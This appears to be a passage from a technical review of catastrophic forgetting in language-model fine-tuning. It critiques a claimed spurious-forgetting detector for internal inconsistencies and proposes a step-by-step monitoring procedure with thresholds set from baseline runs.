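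The same problem could arise when developers use an internal signal to prevent forgetting. Du and colleagues, for example, penalised changes in the projection onto the refusal direction. After such training, a stable projection is no longer independent evidence that the model has kept its refusal behaviour, so developers need a different test to check this.

### A claimed detector of spurious forgetting

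*Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Wang, 2025) describes a system for distinguishing spurious forgetting from real knowledge loss during training. Its reported accuracy is 86.2% to 90.6% on text classification with Qwen models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, but the evidence for this result is very weak.

The system combines two scores:

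$$R = 0.4A+0.4C+0.2G, \qquad S = 0.4(1-A)+0.4R+0.2\,\Delta P.$$

A measures how closely the model's output matches the correct answer, C is the similarity of its hidden states to earlier ones, G is the size of the gradient and ΔP is the drop in performance. The system reports spurious forgetting if S and R are both above 0.6 and A is below 0.7. It needs correct answers to calculate A, and it uses ΔP as an input even though ΔP is the loss it is supposed to detect. Wang reports no lead times.

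The formulas don't reproduce the paper's own example of a detected case. In that example, A is 0.48, G is 0.12 and accuracy is about 26 points below its recovered level. Even with a perfect similarity of 1, R is 0.62 and S is 0.51, below the threshold.

The two kinds of forgetting are also poorly defined. Wang produced the "spurious" cases by freezing the bottom 30% of the layers and the "true" cases by training for ten passes with little of the old data. A detector could score well by recognising these training procedures without measuring what the model still knows. Zheng and colleagues also froze the bottom layers, but to reduce spurious forgetting.

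The reported error rates don't fit the accuracy either. One setting has a false positive rate of 3.2% and a false negative rate of 4.1%, which for two classes implies an accuracy of about 96%, but the reported accuracy is 88.4%. Also, 84.1% is listed as the accuracy on true forgetting in one table and on spurious forgetting in another.

Wang also describes fine-tuning the models through Ollama, a program for running finished models, and the reference list has placeholders instead of some authors' names. Combining several signals could still be useful, but these results are no reason to trust this detector.

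### A monitoring procedure

The better-supported findings suggest the following procedure for a language model, but it is conjectural as a whole because the evidence for its parts comes from different models and kinds of forgetting.

| Step | What to do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Choose inputs | Use held-out examples of each important old ability, plus general text | Supported by Wu's experiments on two models |
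| Choose a reference | Save the checkpoint at which each ability last worked | Supported by the same experiments |
| Measure signals | Track logit margins where the correct answer is known, and drift and CKA elsewhere | Partly supported; the combination is conjectural |
| Set the timing | Check often at the start of training, then less often | Conjectural |
| Set thresholds | Use harmless runs of the same model as a baseline | Conjectural |
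| Confirm an alarm | Test the outputs, then retrain a copy of the model if they fail | Supported |
| Keep an independent check | Leave at least one signal out of the training objective | Supported for unlearning; conjectural for ordinary fine-tuning |

The choice of inputs matters because a damaging run can look safe on general text. In Wu's Llama-3-8B experiment, the memory table caused far less drift on math problems than merged LoRA (4.9% versus 39.0%) but a larger rise in loss on the learned languages (0.69 versus 0.46).

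Tracking several signals helps because CKA, drift and margins miss different cases of forgetting. KL divergence on the new task is a useful addition when old data are unavailable, although *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also treats it as an incomplete predictor.

Early checks have to be frequent because forgetting can be fast. The toy transformer lost its ordinary ability within 20 steps, and Zheng and colleagues' model lost most of its score on old facts within 150. A developer could check every five steps at first and every hundred once the signals have settled, but the right intervals depend on the learning rate and the model.

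To set a threshold, the developer could fine-tune the model 19 times in ways that output tests show to be harmless, and record the signal's highest value in each run. A new run then triggers the alarm if its signal exceeds all 19 values. If the new run is also harmless and comparable to the others, the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 20. That is the chance for the whole run, however often the developer checks the signal, provided that every run is checked on the same schedule. Each additional signal with its own threshold raises the chance of a false alarm, and a different learning rate or type of data may require new baseline runs.

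Harmless runs contain no losses, so the developer can't use them to estimate how many losses the warnings miss. The developer also needs runs known to cause forgetting, preferably of several kinds and at several speeds.

After an alarm, the developer should save the checkpoint and test the old ability with more than one prompt format. If the model passes but its margins have shrunk, training can continue with more frequent checks. If it fails, the developer can retrain a copy on part of the old material and test it on independent facts, or compare its relearning speed with that of a model that never had the ability. Luo, Lee and colleagues' bilingual model relearned French immediately until its representations deteriorated, and much more slowly afterwards. The developer should keep running ordinary output tests even when no alarm sounds, because the monitor covers only the abilities and inputs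 someone chose to include.
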